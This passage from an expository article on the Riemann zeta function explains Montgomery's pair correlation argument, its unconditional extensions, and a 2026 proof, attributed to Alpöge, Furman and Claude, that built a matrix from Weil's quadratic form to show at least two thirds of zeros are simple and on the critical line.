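with $T^{\alpha(\rho-\rho')}$ in place of $T^{i\alpha(\gamma-\gamma')}$. If every zero is on the critical line then $\beta = \beta' = \frac12$, and the two expressions are the same. If some zeros are off the line, there are two different sums, and each lacks a property that the argument needs. The sum that uses only heights still has nonnegative weights, but the primes no longer give its value. The sum that uses complex differences still comes to $\frac43N$, but some of its weights can be negative.

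In the complex sum, $u$ has an imaginary part proportional to $(\beta - \beta')\log T$, so the weight of a pair of zeros is also complex. Only the real part of the weight contributes to the sum, because the imaginary parts cancel between each pair and its mirror image in the critical line.

Suppose two zeros near height one million had real parts 0.6 and 0.4. If their heights were equal, the pair would have weight 1.82, more than a coinciding pair on the line would have. If their heights differed by one average gap, the weight would be about −0.20. Near height $10^{100}$, a pair with the same real parts would have a weight of about $4.7 \times 10^{16}$ at equal heights, and about $-4.7 \times 10^{16}$ at heights half an average gap apart.

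Montgomery's inequality therefore fails. In the example with 600 zeros, the total of 800 might consist of 1,100 from the coinciding pairs and −300 from the others. Then $D$ would be 1,100, and $2N - D$ would guarantee only 100 simple zeros instead of 400. With more cancellation, it would guarantee none.

Lamzouri points out that without some information about the real parts of the zeros, we cannot find a suitable kernel whose real part stays nonnegative at complex values of $u$. As far as anyone could prove, the real parts of two zeros can differ by almost 1, and multiplying by $\log T$ stretches that difference without limit as $T$ grows. A fixed kernel $K$ would therefore need a nonnegative real part throughout the complex plane. Kernels blended from waves as above are entire, meaning complex-differentiable everywhere, and an entire function with this property has to be constant. This is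 because $e^{-K}$ has absolute value $e^{-\operatorname{Re}K}$, which is never more than 1, and Liouville's theorem states that a bounded entire function is constant. A constant kernel would give every pair the same weight, so the total for 600 zeros would be 360,000, which is far too large to be useful.

### Evaluating the sum without the hypothesis

Fifty years after Montgomery's paper, several mathematicians set about finding out how much of the argument survives without the Riemann hypothesis. Aryan (2019), in *On an extension of the Landau-Gonek formula*, evaluated the Fejér sum over complex differences unconditionally. The starting point was a formula that Edmund Landau proved in 1911, which says that for a fixed $x > 1$

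$$\sum_{0<\gamma<T} x^\rho = -\frac{T}{2\pi}\Lambda(x) + O(\log T),$$

where $\Lambda(x)$ is $\log p$ if $x$ is a power of a prime $p$, and 0 otherwise. The sum over the zeros is thus large when $x$ is a prime power and small when it isn't. Aryan weighted each zero by a sum over the zeros near it, which turns Landau's sum over single zeros into a sum over pairs. At $x = 1$ this gives the Fejér sum. For frequencies up to some $\alpha$ below 1, its value is $\frac1\alpha + \frac\alpha3$ per zero, which approaches $\frac43$ as $\alpha$ approaches 1.

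To get from there to simple zeros, Aryan still had to assume something about the zeros off the line. One sufficient assumption is a zero-density hypothesis, which limits how many zeros can lie to the right of each vertical line in the critical strip. It is weaker than the Riemann hypothesis, because it permits some zeros off the critical line, and it again gives two thirds. Another sufficient assumption is that the off-line zeros are well separated from one another and not too close to the line. A related calculation in the same paper, with a bell-shaped weight, helps to explain why separation matters. An off-line zero adds a large positive amount to a known total, and only other zeros very near it can offset that amount, so there cannot be many isolated off-line zeros. Clusters are harder to rule out, and Aryan acknowledged that assuming there are none is troublesome.

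Baluyot, Goldston and colleagues (2023), in *An unconditional Montgomery Theorem for Pair Correlation of Zeros*, extended the evaluation from the Fejér kernel to all of $F(\alpha)$. With $\rho - \rho'$ in place of $i(\gamma-\gamma')$, the function takes the values Montgomery found for $\alpha$ between −1 and 1, whether or not the Riemann hypothesis is true. The proof hardly differs from his. The prime side had never depended on the hypothesis, and on the zero side the extra work is mostly checking that any zeros off the critical line don't spoil the error terms. The theorem covers any reasonable kernel built from the permitted frequencies, so anyone looking for a better kernel could now use the theorem to calculate its total.

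### Zeros in a narrow box

Baluyot and colleagues chose a variant of a kernel that Kai-Man Tsang had introduced in 1993. Its real part is positive on the real axis and in a strip around it, so the weight of a pair of zeros has a positive real part as long as $\beta$ and $\beta'$ differ by less than $1/\log T$. If all the zeros with heights between $T^{3/8}$ and $T$ lie within $1/(2\log T)$ of the critical line, then every pair of them meets this condition, and Montgomery's step of discarding the non-coinciding pairs is valid again. At least 61.7% of the zeros are then simple. This is less than two thirds because the kernel's real part has to stay positive in the whole strip, and such kernels have larger totals than the Fejér kernel.

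The 2023 paper included a remark that the method gives no information about whether any zeros are on the critical line. Two years later the same four mathematicians showed that it does. Baluyot, Goldston and colleagues (2025), in *Pair Correlation of Zeros of the Riemann Zeta Function I*, assumed that all the zeros with heights between $T$ and $2T$ satisfy

$$\left|\beta - \tfrac12\right| < \frac{b}{2\log T},$$

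so that they lie in a tall, narrow box centred on the line. If $b = 0.3185$, at least 2/3 of the zeros are both simple and exactly on the line. If $b = 0.001$, the proportion is at least 67.25%.

These boxes are very narrow. With $b = 0.3185$, a zero can lie at most 2.5% of the average gap between zeros away from the line. At a height of three trillion, this limit is about 0.0055, and it shrinks as the height grows. With $b = 0.001$, the limit is 0.008% of the average gap. At the time, the only regions proved unconditionally to contain no zeros were thin strips along the two edges of the critical strip, and those strips also get thinner with height. The box assumption was therefore still far beyond what anyone could prove, though it did not assume that any zero was on the line.

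### Why off-line pairs count as double zeros

The method detects zeros on the line for a simple reason that went unnoticed for a long time. In *Zeta zeros on the critical line*, Goldston and Suriajaya write that for 50 years nobody, Goldston included, seems to have thought seriously about Montgomery's proof without the Riemann hypothesis. They describe a "mental block" and say they spent almost two years weakening the assumptions on Montgomery's inequality before they saw the connection with the critical line. The useful step was to suppose that the hypothesis is false and ask what $D$ then counts.

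An off-line zero has a mirror image at the same height. If both are simple, they make two entries in the list and four coinciding pairs, just as a double zero on the line does, so they use two of the spare pairs. In the example with 600 zeros and at most 800 coinciding pairs, there can be at most 100 double zeros and off-line pairs in total, so at least 400 zeros are simple and on the line.

Kannan Soundararajan suggested a neat way to write this down. Let $H$ be the number of zeros at a given height, counted with multiplicity. Under the Riemann hypothesis $H$ is just $m$, and without it Goldston and Suriajaya call $H$ the horizontal multiplicity. If $H = 1$, the zero at that height must be simple, and it must be on the line, since otherwise its mirror image would make $H$ at least 2. Adding up $2 - H$ over the list, as Montgomery did with $2 - m$, gives

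$$N_0^s \ge 2N - D.$$

This inequality is unconditional. If $D$ is at most $CN$ in the limit for some constant $C$, then at least a proportion $2 - C$ of the zeros are simple and on the critical line. When $C = \frac43$, this proportion is two thirds, the same as Montgomery obtained for simple zeros alone.

A double zero off the line, together with its mirror image, makes four entries at one height and 16 coinciding pairs. That uses 12 spare pairs, or three per entry, so with $C = \frac43$ at most one ninth of the zeros can be both multiple and off the line, and at least 8/9 are simple, on the line, or both. The same count shows that the average of the proportion that are simple and the proportion that are on the line is at least 5/6, but it does not determine which proportion is larger.

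The difficulty was to prove an unconditional bound with $C$ below 2. Methods going back to Atle Selberg in the 1940s give a constant much larger than 2. Assuming more about the differences between heights would also have been enough. In *Pair Correlation Conjecture for the Zeros of the Riemann Zeta-function I*, Goldston, Lee and colleagues (2025) showed that Montgomery's full pair correlation conjecture implies that 100% of the zeros, in the limit, are simple and on the line.

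### What remained in 2026

In March 2026, Goldston and Suriajaya (2026), in *Zeta Zeros in a Narrow Vertical Box*, gave a shorter proof of the box result for the case where $b$ tends to 0. They went back to the Fejér kernel and used an estimate that Selberg had published in 1946. It says that when $u$ moves off the real axis, so that $\pi u$ changes from $x$ to $x + iy$ with $y \ge 0$, the kernel changes by at most a constant times

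$$\frac{y\,e^{2y}}{1 + x^2 + y^2}.$$

Inside the box, $y$ is at most $b/2$. Over all pairs, these changes add up to at most a constant times $bN$, which is negligible as $b$ tends to 0. The sum over complex differences, whose value is known, therefore agrees in the limit with the sum over heights, whose weights are nonnegative. Applying Montgomery's inequality to the sum over heights gives $C = \frac43$.

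Everything in this proof comes from papers published in 1946, 1973 and 1978. Goldston and Suriajaya conclude that if number theorists had started from the box assumption instead of the Riemann hypothesis, they could have used pair correlation to detect zeros on the line within a few years of Montgomery's paper. The proof needs the box assumption to compare the two sums. The factor $e^{2y}$ is harmless when $y$ is small, but when the real parts of two zeros differ by a fixed amount, it is a power of $T$ and the comparison fails.

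Alpöge and Furman credit Goldston and Suriajaya with identifying this failure of positivity as the remaining obstacle and asking what would follow from removing it. The August proof works with the whole total and discards no pairs. It does not make the individual weights positive, which Lamzouri's observation about kernels shows is impossible. Up to a choice of smoothing, the sum of squares of the proof's matrix is the same Fejér sum over complex differences, with the same value of $\frac43N$.

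## Turning the zeros into a matrix

The symmetric matrix $G$ in the August 2026 proof comes from a quadratic form that André Weil introduced in 1952. Weil's form comes from the explicit formula.

### The explicit formula

It helps to write each nontrivial zero as $\rho = \frac12 + iz$, which means that

$$z = \gamma - i\left(\beta - \tfrac12\right).$$

The number $z$ is real exactly when the zero is on the critical line. A zero at $0.7 + 1000i$ would have $z = 1000 - 0.2i$, and its mirror image at $0.3 + 1000i$ would have $z = 1000 + 0.2i$. A mirrored pair of zeros off the line therefore becomes a pair of complex conjugates.

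Let $h$ be a smooth even function that is 0 outside some bounded interval, and let

$$\hat h(z) = \int h(u)\,e^{-izu}\,du$$

be its Fourier transform. The integral makes sense for complex $z$ as well as real $z$, because $h$ vanishes far out. The explicit formula is

$$\sum_\rho m_\rho\,\hat h(z_\rho) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} \hat h(\tau)\,\mu(\tau)\,d\tau + \hat h\!\left(\tfrac i2\right) + \hat h\!\left(-\tfrac i2\right) - 2\sum_{n\ge1}\frac{\Lambda(n)}{\sqrt n}\,h(\log n),$$

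where the sum on the left runs over all distinct nontrivial zeros, above and below the real axis, and $\Lambda(n)$ is again $\log p$ for powers of a prime $p$ and 0 otherwise. The function $\mu$ comes from the gamma factor in the functional equation:

$$\mu(\tau) = \frac{1}{2\pi}\left(\operatorname{Re}\frac{\Gamma'}{\Gamma}\!\left(\tfrac14 + \tfrac{i\tau}{2}\right) - \log\pi\right) \approx \frac{1}{2\pi}\log\frac{|\tau|}{2\pi}.$$

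This is the average number of zeros per unit of height, about 1.9 at height one million. The integral is what the left-hand side would be if the zeros were spread out smoothly, and the other terms correct it. The two terms at $\pm i/2$ come from the point $s = 1$, where zeta is infinite. The last sum is the contribution of the primes, and it has finitely many terms. For example, if $h(u)$ is 0 for $|u| \ge \log 10$, only 2, 3, 4, 5, 7, 8 and 9 appear in it.

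To prove the formula, one integrates $\zeta'/\zeta$ times the test function around a tall rectangle that contains the critical strip. By the residue theorem, each zero inside contributes its multiplicity times the value of the test function there. On the right-hand edge, the Euler product gives $\zeta'/\zeta = -\sum \Lambda(n)/n^s$, which produces the sum over prime powers. The functional equation relates the left-hand edge to the right-hand one and adds the gamma terms.

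Riemann had used a formula of this kind to get from the zeros to the primes. Weil's version goes from the primes to the zeros, and *The Explicit Formula in simple terms* describes the location of the zeros as "well hidden" in it. Anyone can calculate the right-hand side without knowing any of the zeros, and the answer is correct wherever they are.

### Weil's form and his criterion

For two test functions $f$ and $g$, Weil's form is

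$$W(f,g) = \sum_\rho m_\rho\,\hat f(z_\rho)\,\overline{\hat g(\overline{z_\rho})}.$$

This is the left-hand side of the explicit formula for a function $h$ built from $f$ and $g$, so the primes determine it. (That $h$ need not be even, but for every zero at $z$ there is another at $-z$, and the odd part of $h$ cancels.)

Now put $g = f$. If the Riemann hypothesis is true, every $z_\rho$ is real and

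$$W(f,f) = \sum_\rho m_\rho\,|\hat f(z_\rho)|^2,$$

which is never negative. Weil proved the converse too: if $W(f,f) \ge 0$ for every test function $f$, then the Riemann hypothesis is true. To see why, consider an off-line pair $z$ and $\bar z$ of multiplicity $m$. Together they contribute

$$2m\operatorname{Re}\left(\hat f(z)\,\overline{\hat f(\bar z)}\right),$$

and $\hat f$ can take quite different values at the two points. If it is 1 at $z$ and −1 at $\bar z$, the pair contributes $-2m$. With some care, one can choose $f$ so that the other zeros contribute too little to make up for this, and $W(f,f)$ is then negative.

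Weil's criterion turns a question about where the zeros lie into one about the sign of a quantity determined by the primes, but it requires checking every test function. *Weil's quadratic form via the screw function* (2026) credits Hiroyuki Yoshida with the first study of the form restricted to test functions $f$ that vanish outside an interval $[-a,a]$. Yoshida proved in 1992 that the restricted form is positive when $a$ is small, and observed that the Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to its being positive for every $a$. As of August 2026 nobody had proved positivity for every $a$, so Claude's argument had to allow for negative values.

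### The test functions and the matrix

The proof restricts Weil's form to a finite family of test functions, all made from one window, instead of trying to show that the form is positive. The window $\varphi$ is an even function that vanishes outside $[-L/2, L/2]$, where $L = \log(T/2\pi)$. In the simplest case, it equals 1 over most of that interval and falls smoothly to 0 within a distance of 1 from each end. The better window also falls slightly before that, from 1 at the centre to about 0.87 where the final descent begins.

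Multiplying the window by a wave shifts its Fourier transform. The test functions are

$$f_k(u) = \varphi(u)\,e^{i\alpha_k u}, \qquad \alpha_k = T + \frac{2\pi k}{L}, \qquad k = 0, 1, \ldots, d-1,$$

where $d$ is the whole-number part of $LT/2\pi$, so the frequencies $\alpha_k$ form an evenly spaced grid from $T$ to $2T$. The transform of $f_k$ at $z$ is $\hat\varphi(z - \alpha_k)$, which is largest when $z$ is near $\alpha_k$.

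When $T$ is one million, $L$ is about 11.98. The grid points are 0.525 apart, so there are about 1.91 million of them, compared with 1.97 million zeros. The difference between the two counts, as a share of $N$, shrinks like $0.39/\log T$. Alpöge and Furman state a much smaller difference, but their proof doesn't depend on it. Because the window has length $L$, combining two functions on it gives an $h$ that vanishes outside $[-L, L]$. The explicit formula therefore uses only prime powers up to $e^L = T/2\pi$, which is about 159,000 here.

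The matrix $G$ records the value of Weil's form on every pair of test functions, divided by a constant:

$$G_{kl} = \frac{W(f_k, f_l)}{L\int\varphi^2} = \frac{1}{L\int\varphi^2}\sum_\rho m_\rho\,\hat\varphi(z_\rho - \alpha_k)\,\hat\varphi(z_\rho - \alpha_l).$$

For each zero, let $v_\rho$ be the vector whose $k$-th coordinate is $\hat\varphi(z_\rho - \alpha_k)$ divided by the square root of that constant. Then

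$$G = \sum_\rho m_\rho\,v_\rho v_\rho^{\mathsf T},$$

where $vv^{\mathsf T}$ is the matrix with the entry $v_k v_l$ in row $k$ and column $l$. This matrix is symmetric. It is also real, because the vectors of an off-line pair are complex conjugates and their imaginary parts cancel in the sum.

### What each zero contributes

The window is even, so $\hat\varphi$ is real at real points and an on-line zero has a real vector $v$. As a quadratic form, the zero's contribution sends a vector $x$ to $m(v\cdot x)^2$, which is never negative and is 0 for every $x$ perpendicular to $v$. An on-line zero therefore adds one positive direction, whatever its multiplicity $m$.

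For a flat window without the smooth ends, the coordinates of $v$ are

$$v_k = \frac{\sin\pi(w-k)}{\pi(w-k)},$$

where $w$ is the position of the zero measured in grid steps from $\alpha_0$. If the zero is exactly on a grid point, one coordinate is 1 and the rest are 0, so a simple zero adds 1 to a single diagonal entry of $G$. If it is halfway between two grid points, the nearest coordinates are 0.64 and 0.64, the next are −0.21 and −0.21, and so on outward. Its contribution spreads over many entries but still has rank one.

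The vectors of different zeros usually aren't perpendicular, so the eigenvalues of $G$ aren't just the multiplicities. For example, two simple on-line zeros half a grid step apart have vectors with dot product 0.64. On their own, they would give the eigenvalues 1.64 and 0.36, but the trace and rank would both still be 2.

An off-line zero has a complex vector $a + ib$, with $a$ and $b$ real, and its mirror image has the vector $a - ib$. Adding the two contributions gives

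$$m(a+ib)(a+ib)^{\mathsf T} + m(a-ib)(a-ib)^{\mathsf T} = 2m\left(aa^{\mathsf T} - bb^{\mathsf T}\right).$$

As a quadratic form, this is $2m(a\cdot x)^2 - 2m(b\cdot x)^2$, one square with a plus sign and one with a minus sign.

In a toy pair with $m = 1$, the vectors $a$ and $b$ are perpendicular, with $|a|^2 = 2$ and $|b|^2 = 1$. Multiplying $a$ by the matrix $2(aa^{\mathsf T} - bb^{\mathsf T})$ gives $2|a|^2a = 4a$, and multiplying $b$ gives $-2|b|^2b = -2b$. The matrix sends every vector perpendicular to both to 0. Its nonzero eigenvalues are therefore 4 and −2, and its trace is 2, the same as for two simple zeros on the line.

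### Why the trace is about $N$

The trace of 2 in the toy example is typical. Alpöge and Furman prove that if the grid continues indefinitely in both directions, then

$$\sum_{k=-\infty}^{\infty}\hat\varphi(z-\alpha_k)^2 = L\int\varphi^2$$

for every complex number $z$. The right-hand side is the constant by which $G$ was divided, so the squared coordinates of $v_\rho$ add up to exactly 1, and a zero of multiplicity $m$ contributes $m$ to the trace wherever it lies.

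For the flat window, the identity follows from a formula of Euler's:

$$\sum_{k=-\infty}^{\infty}\frac{1}{(w-k)^2} = \frac{\pi^2}{\sin^2\pi w}.$$

Moving $w$ by a whole number doesn't change $\sin^2\pi w$, so the sum of $v_k^2$ is $\frac{\sin^2\pi w}{\pi^2}$ times the left-hand side of Euler's formula, and this product is 1. For the zero halfway between two grid points, the squares are 0.405, 0.045, 0.016 and so on, each appearing twice. Euler's formula also holds for complex $w$, so the sum is 1 for zeros off the line too.

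Other windows need Poisson summation, which converts a sum over points spaced $2\pi/L$ apart into a sum of Fourier transform values at multiples of $L$. Because the window has length $L$, the transform vanishes at every nonzero multiple. In the term at 0, the two waves that contain $z$ cancel, leaving the integral of $\varphi^2$. With a wider spacing, other terms would generally remain, and the trace would depend on where the zeros are.

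The identity also explains the choices in the toy example. For an off-line zero, the squared coordinates add up to

$$\sum_k (a_k + ib_k)^2 = |a|^2 - |b|^2 + 2i\,a\cdot b = 1.$$

So $a$ and $b$ are always perpendicular on the full grid, and $|a|^2$ is always exactly 1 more than $|b|^2$. Lamzouri later used the second fact in a proof with functions in place of vectors. The lengths themselves depend on how far the pair is from the line. If the two real parts are $\frac12 + \delta$ and $\frac12 - \delta$, a more general form of the summation identity gives, for the flat window,

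$$|a|^2 + |b|^2 = S, \qquad S = \frac{\sinh(L\delta)}{L\delta},$$

where $\sinh x = \frac12(e^x - e^{-x})$. A pair of simple zeros therefore has the eigenvalues $1 + S$ and $1 - S$. For $T$ equal to one million, they are as follows.

| Real parts of the pair | Positive eigenvalue | Negative eigenvalue | Trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51 and 0.49 | 2.002 | −0.002 | 2 |
| 0.6 and 0.4 | 2.26 | −0.26 | 2 |
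| 0.7 and 0.3 | 3.27 | −1.27 | 2 |
| 0.737 and 0.263 | 4.00 | −2.00 | 2 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 13.57 | −11.57 | 2 |

A pair very close to the line is almost indistinguishable from a double zero on it, which would have the single eigenvalue 2. As the pair moves away from the line, one eigenvalue quickly becomes large and positive and the other large and negative. For $T = 10^{100}$, a pair at 0.7 and 0.3 would have eigenvalues of about $7.6\times10^{17}$ and $-7.6\times10^{17}$, but their sum would still be 2. The proof can't bound the eigenvalues for individual zeros, but it doesn't need such bounds to use the trace.

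The actual grid stops at $T$ and $2T$, so zeros near the ends lose part of their trace. With a flat window, an on-line zero half a step below the first grid point keeps exactly half of its trace. An off-line pair near an end can lose much more, leaving its trace far from 2. But few zeros are close enough to an end for this to matter. Alpöge and Furman show that the total error in the trace is at most a constant times $\sqrt T(\log T)^2$. At $T = 10^{12}$, leaving the constant aside, that is less than 0.02% of $N$. The trace of $G$ therefore differs from $N$ by a proportion that vanishes as $T$ grows, with no assumption about where the zeros lie.

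### Limiting the positive eigenvalues

Suppose there are $p$ distinct off-line pairs. Each has one positive eigenvalue on its own, but their vectors overlap, and the eigenvalues of a sum of matrices generally aren't the eigenvalues of its parts. The proof requires that the overlaps can't create extra positive eigenvalues.

Sylvester's law of inertia makes this manageable. According to the law, the positive index of a quadratic form is the same in every coordinate system, and it equals the largest dimension of a space on which the form is positive for every nonzero vector. Write $Q$ for the part of $G$ that comes from the off-line pairs. It sends $x$ to

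$$\sum_{\text{pairs}} 2m\left[(a\cdot x)^2 - (b\cdot x)^2\right].$$

If $Q$ had $p+1$ positive eigenvalues, it would be positive at every nonzero vector in some space of dimension $p+1$. The equations $a\cdot x = 0$, one for each of the $p$ pairs, impose only $p$ linear conditions, so some nonzero $x$ in that space would satisfy them all. Only the terms with minus signs would remain for that $x$, so $Q$ could not be positive there, which is a contradiction. The positive index of $Q$ is therefore at most $p$.

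The argument doesn't depend on the distances between the pairs or on how far they are from the line, and it works even if some of the vectors coincide. The same reasoning shows that the part of $G$ from the on-line zeros has no negative eigenvalues and has rank at most the number of distinct on-line zeros. The trace of this part is at most the number of on-line zeros counted with multiplicity, because cutting off the grid only removes squares of real numbers.

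Sylvester's law also lets the proof keep the original test functions $f_k$, since the positive index doesn't depend on the coordinates. These functions are not perpendicular to one another, because of the window's smooth ends, and the usual first step would be to replace them with a perpendicular set. According to Claude's first draft of Alpöge and Furman's paper, that would mean dividing by some extremely small numbers and would produce a badly behaved matrix.

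### Why the window has smooth ends

Weil's form contains every nontrivial zero, so $G$ includes contributions from zeros far outside the range from $T$ to $2T$. These have to be negligible, because the proof compares $G$ with the number of zeros in that range only. A distant zero on the line has small coordinates, but for a zero off the line the Fourier transform of the window can grow by a factor of up to about $T^{1/4}$, and the zero's distance from the grid has to compensate.

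How well it does so depends on how the window falls to 0 at its ends. The transform falls off like 1 over the distance if the window drops abruptly from 1 to 0, and like 1 over the square of the distance if it descends smoothly enough. At $T = 10^{12}$, the growth factor can reach about 630. For a zero $10^6$ below the grid, an abrupt window divides the growth factor by $10^6$ at the nearest grid point, while a smooth one divides it by about $10^{12}$.

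Alpöge and Furman keep all the zeros with heights between $T - \sqrt T$ and $2T + \sqrt T$, and treat the rest as an error. The two margins of width $\sqrt T$ contain a negligible share of the zeros. With a smooth window, the absolute values of the error's eigenvalues add up to at most a constant times $1/\sqrt T$. For an abrupt window, the same estimate gives a weaker bound of about $\sqrt T\log T$. That is still small compared with $N$, but the proof also uses the sum of squares of $G$, where the error could be as large as $T(\log T)^2$, which is more than $N$.

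Even a tiny error could make an eigenvalue of 0 slightly positive and change the positive index. The proof therefore applies its limits on rank and positive index only to the nearby zeros. It uses the fact that the remainder is small only for the trace and the sum of squares.

### Bombieri's negative eigenvalues

The link between off-line pairs and the signs of eigenvalues is older than Claude's proof. In *Remarks on Weil's quadratic functional in the theory of prime numbers, I*, Bombieri (2000) rewrote Weil's form as a quadratic form in infinitely many variables and studied its finite truncations. He proved that if the Riemann hypothesis is false but only finitely many zeros are off the line, then a large enough truncation has exactly as many negative eigenvalues as there are off-line pairs.

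Zimeng Ye gives Bombieri more credit in *Zeros of the Riemann zeta function on the critical line*, a November 2026 paper with the same main title as Feng's. Ye traces the whole argument about signs to Theorem 9 of Bombieri's paper, whereas Alpöge and Furman credit Bombieri with the observation about negative eigenvalues. The two accounts differ little mathematically. Each pair has one eigenvalue of each sign, so the reasoning that limits the negative eigenvalues also limits the positive ones.

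A negative eigenvalue in the part of $G$ that comes from nearby zeros would prove that an off-line pair exists, but finding none would not prove that the zeros are on the line. A pair with real parts 0.51 and 0.49 contributes a negative eigenvalue of only 0.002 in size, which the positive contributions of neighbouring zeros can easily hide.

The August proof uses the positive eigenvalues instead. An off-line pair accounts for at least two zeros but contributes at most one positive eigenvalue, so if the matrix has enough positive eigenvalues, many of the zeros must lie on the line. Alpöge and Furman know of no earlier work that combined the rank or the number of positive eigenvalues with the sum of squares, which the primes determine. Anthropic credits the advance to "the courage to treat the entire space", handling the positive and negative directions together without first separating the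 overlapping contributions of different zeros.

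## Measuring the matrix with primes

The trace of $G$ is close to $N$ because each zero contributes its multiplicity, wherever it lies. The sum of squares also depends on how the vectors of different zeros overlap. Two simple on-line zeros far apart contribute $1^2 + 1^2 = 2$. If they are half a grid step apart, their eigenvalues are 1.64 and 0.36, whose squares add up to 2.81. Taken over all the zeros, the sum of squares is

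$$\sum_{\rho,\rho'} m_\rho\, m_{\rho'}\,(v_\rho\cdot v_{\rho'})^2,$$

and nobody can evaluate this directly without knowing where the zeros are. The explicit formula gives the same number in terms of primes.

### From matrix entries to a double integral

The explicit formula is easier to use here if its right-hand side is a single integral. Let $X = e^L = T/2\pi$, the point beyond which the test functions use no prime powers. For a test function $h$ that vanishes outside $[-L, L]$,

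$$\sum_\rho m_\rho\,\hat h(z_\rho) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\hat h(\tau)\,\nu(\tau)\,d\tau, \qquad \nu = \mu + P + \Pi,$$

where $\mu$ is the smooth density of zeros from the gamma factor and

$$P(\tau) = -\frac1\pi\sum_{n\le X}\frac{\Lambda(n)}{\sqrt n}\cos(\tau\log n).$$

As before, $\Lambda(n)$ is $\log p$ when $n$ is a power of a prime $p$ and 0 otherwise, so $\Lambda(8) = \log 2$ and $\Lambda(10) = 0$. The remaining term $\Pi$ accounts for the point $s = 1$, where zeta is infinite. It is tiny at the heights that matter. At height one million, it is at most about 0.0012, while $\mu$ is about 1.9.

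Integrating against $\nu$ gives the same answer as adding over the actual zeros, on or off the line. Every entry of $G$ is therefore an integral against $\nu$, apart from the negligible contribution of distant zeros. With the flat window, for example, the diagonal entries are approximately

$$G_{kk} \approx 1 - \frac2L\sum_{n\le X}\frac{\Lambda(n)}{\sqrt n}\left(1 - \frac{\log n}{L}\right)\cos(\alpha_k\log n).$$

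When $T$ is one million, the prime 2 changes such an entry by at most 0.077. Each prime power has a small effect, but there are many of them.

Squaring an entry turns its integral over $\tau$ into a double integral over $\tau$ and $\tau'$. Adding up the squares over all rows and columns then produces the factor

$$\left(\sum_k \hat\varphi(\tau-\alpha_k)\,\hat\varphi(\tau'-\alpha_k)\right)^2.$$

On the full grid, the Poisson summation that fixed the trace also shows that this factor depends only on the difference $\tau - \tau'$. For the flat window it is a multiple of the Fejér kernel $k$ from Montgomery's argument, and the result is

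$$\text{sum of squares of } G \approx \int_T^{2T}\!\!\int_T^{2T} k\!\left(\frac{(\tau-\tau')L}{2\pi}\right)\nu(\tau)\,\nu(\tau')\,d\tau\,d\tau'.$$

Replacing the actual grid with the full one and limiting both integrals to the range from $T$ to $2T$ together introduce an error of at most a constant times $N\log\log T/\log T$. This is the largest error in the calculation, and Alpöge and Furman attribute the $\log\log T$ in the theorem's rate of convergence to it.

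Most of the kernel's weight lies where $\tau$ and $\tau'$ are within about one average gap of each other, so the integral compares the density $\nu$ with itself at nearby heights. Multiplying out $\nu(\tau)\nu(\tau')$ gives a smooth part, a part with two prime sums, and several mixed terms.

### The smooth part and the mixed terms

Over a distance of one average gap, $\mu$ hardly changes, and throughout the range from $T$ to $2T$ it is close to $L/2\pi$. The kernel integrates to $2\pi/L$. The smooth part is therefore about

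$$T\left(\frac{L}{2\pi}\right)^2\frac{2\pi}{L} = \frac{TL}{2\pi},$$

which is $N$ up to a proportion that vanishes as $T$ grows.

If $\nu$ were exactly $L/2\pi$ everywhere, $G$ with the flat window would be the identity matrix, because waves whose frequencies differ by multiples of $2\pi/L$ are perpendicular on an interval of length $L$. The identity has one eigenvalue of 1 for each of the roughly $N$ test functions, so the squares of its eigenvalues sum to about $N$. Any excess over $N$ in the sum of squares measures how far the primes move $G$ from the identity.

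The mixed terms are negligible because a wave multiplied by a smooth function averages out. For instance, the integral of $\cos(\tau\log 2)$ from $T$ to $2T$ is at most $2/\log 2$, or about 2.9, however large $T$ is. Adding up the products of $\mu$ with all the waves in $P$ gives at most a constant times $\sqrt T$. The terms containing $\Pi$ are small because $\Pi$ is small. Alpöge and Furman state a bound of about $\sqrt T$ for these too, but the estimates they use give only $T/\log T$ for the product of $\Pi$ and $P$. Anthropic's *67% of the zeroes are on the line*, an informal note for experts that accompanied the paper, gives the correct, weaker bound. The weaker bound is still enough because $N$ is of order $T\log T$.

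### Each prime power paired with itself

Multiplying out $P(\tau)P(\tau')$ gives a product of two waves for every pair of prime powers. When both waves come from the same $n$, with $y = \log n$,

$$\cos(\tau y)\cos(\tau' y) = \tfrac12\cos((\tau-\tau')y) + \tfrac12\cos((\tau+\tau')y).$$

The wave in $\tau+\tau'$ averages out. The wave in $\tau-\tau'$ doesn't, because the kernel keeps $\tau$ and $\tau'$ close together. In the blend of waves that makes up the Fejér kernel, frequency $y$ has a weight proportional to $1 - \frac yL$, so integrating the kernel against $\cos((\tau-\tau')y)$ gives $\frac{2\pi}{L}(1 - \frac yL)$. The prime powers paired with themselves therefore contribute

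$$\frac{T}{\pi L}\sum_{n\le X}\frac{\Lambda(n)^2}{n}\left(1-\frac{\log n}{L}\right).$$

To evaluate this, the proof needs one fact about primes:

$$\sum_{n\le x}\frac{\Lambda(n)^2}{n} = \tfrac12(\log x)^2 + O(\log x).$$

Gauss estimated that a number near $t$ is prime with probability about $1/\log t$, so the sum should be roughly the integral of $\frac{(\log t)^2}{t}\cdot\frac1{\log t}$ from $1$ to $x$, which is $\frac12(\log x)^2$. At $x = 100$ the sum is 9.35 and $\frac12(\log x)^2$ is 10.60.

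A proof doesn't need the prime number theorem, the precise form of Gauss's estimate. Ye's November 2026 paper, *Zeros of the Riemann zeta function on the critical line*, includes an elementary argument that starts from factorials. Factoring $m!$ into primes gives

$$\log(m!) = \sum_{d\le m}\Lambda(d)\left\lfloor\frac md\right\rfloor,$$

where the brackets mean rounding down. For $m = 10$ the right-hand side is $8\log2 + 4\log3 + 2\log5 + \log7$, and $10!$ is indeed $2^8\cdot3^4\cdot5^2\cdot7$. Removing the rounding changes the sum by at most a constant times $m$, by an old bound of Chebyshev's on the primes. Stirling's formula says that $\log(m!)$ is $m\log m$ with an error of the same order. Dividing by $m$ shows that the sum of $\Lambda(d)/d$ up to $m$ is $\log m + O(1)$. Weighting each term by $\log d$ turns $\log m$ into $\frac12(\log m)^2$, and for primes $\Lambda(d)\log d$ is the same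 as $\Lambda(d)^2$. The two differ for higher prime powers, but those differences add up to something bounded.

The factor $1 - \frac{\log n}{L}$ now has to be included. Write $w = \log n/L$, which runs from 0 to 1. The sum of $\Lambda(n)^2/n$ up to a given $w$ is about $\frac12L^2w^2$, so a short range $dw$ accounts for $L^2w\,dw$, and the weighted sum is about

$$L^2\int_0^1 w(1-w)\,dw = \frac{L^2}{6}.$$

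Multiplying by $T/\pi L$ gives $TL/6\pi$, which is $N/3$ in the limit.

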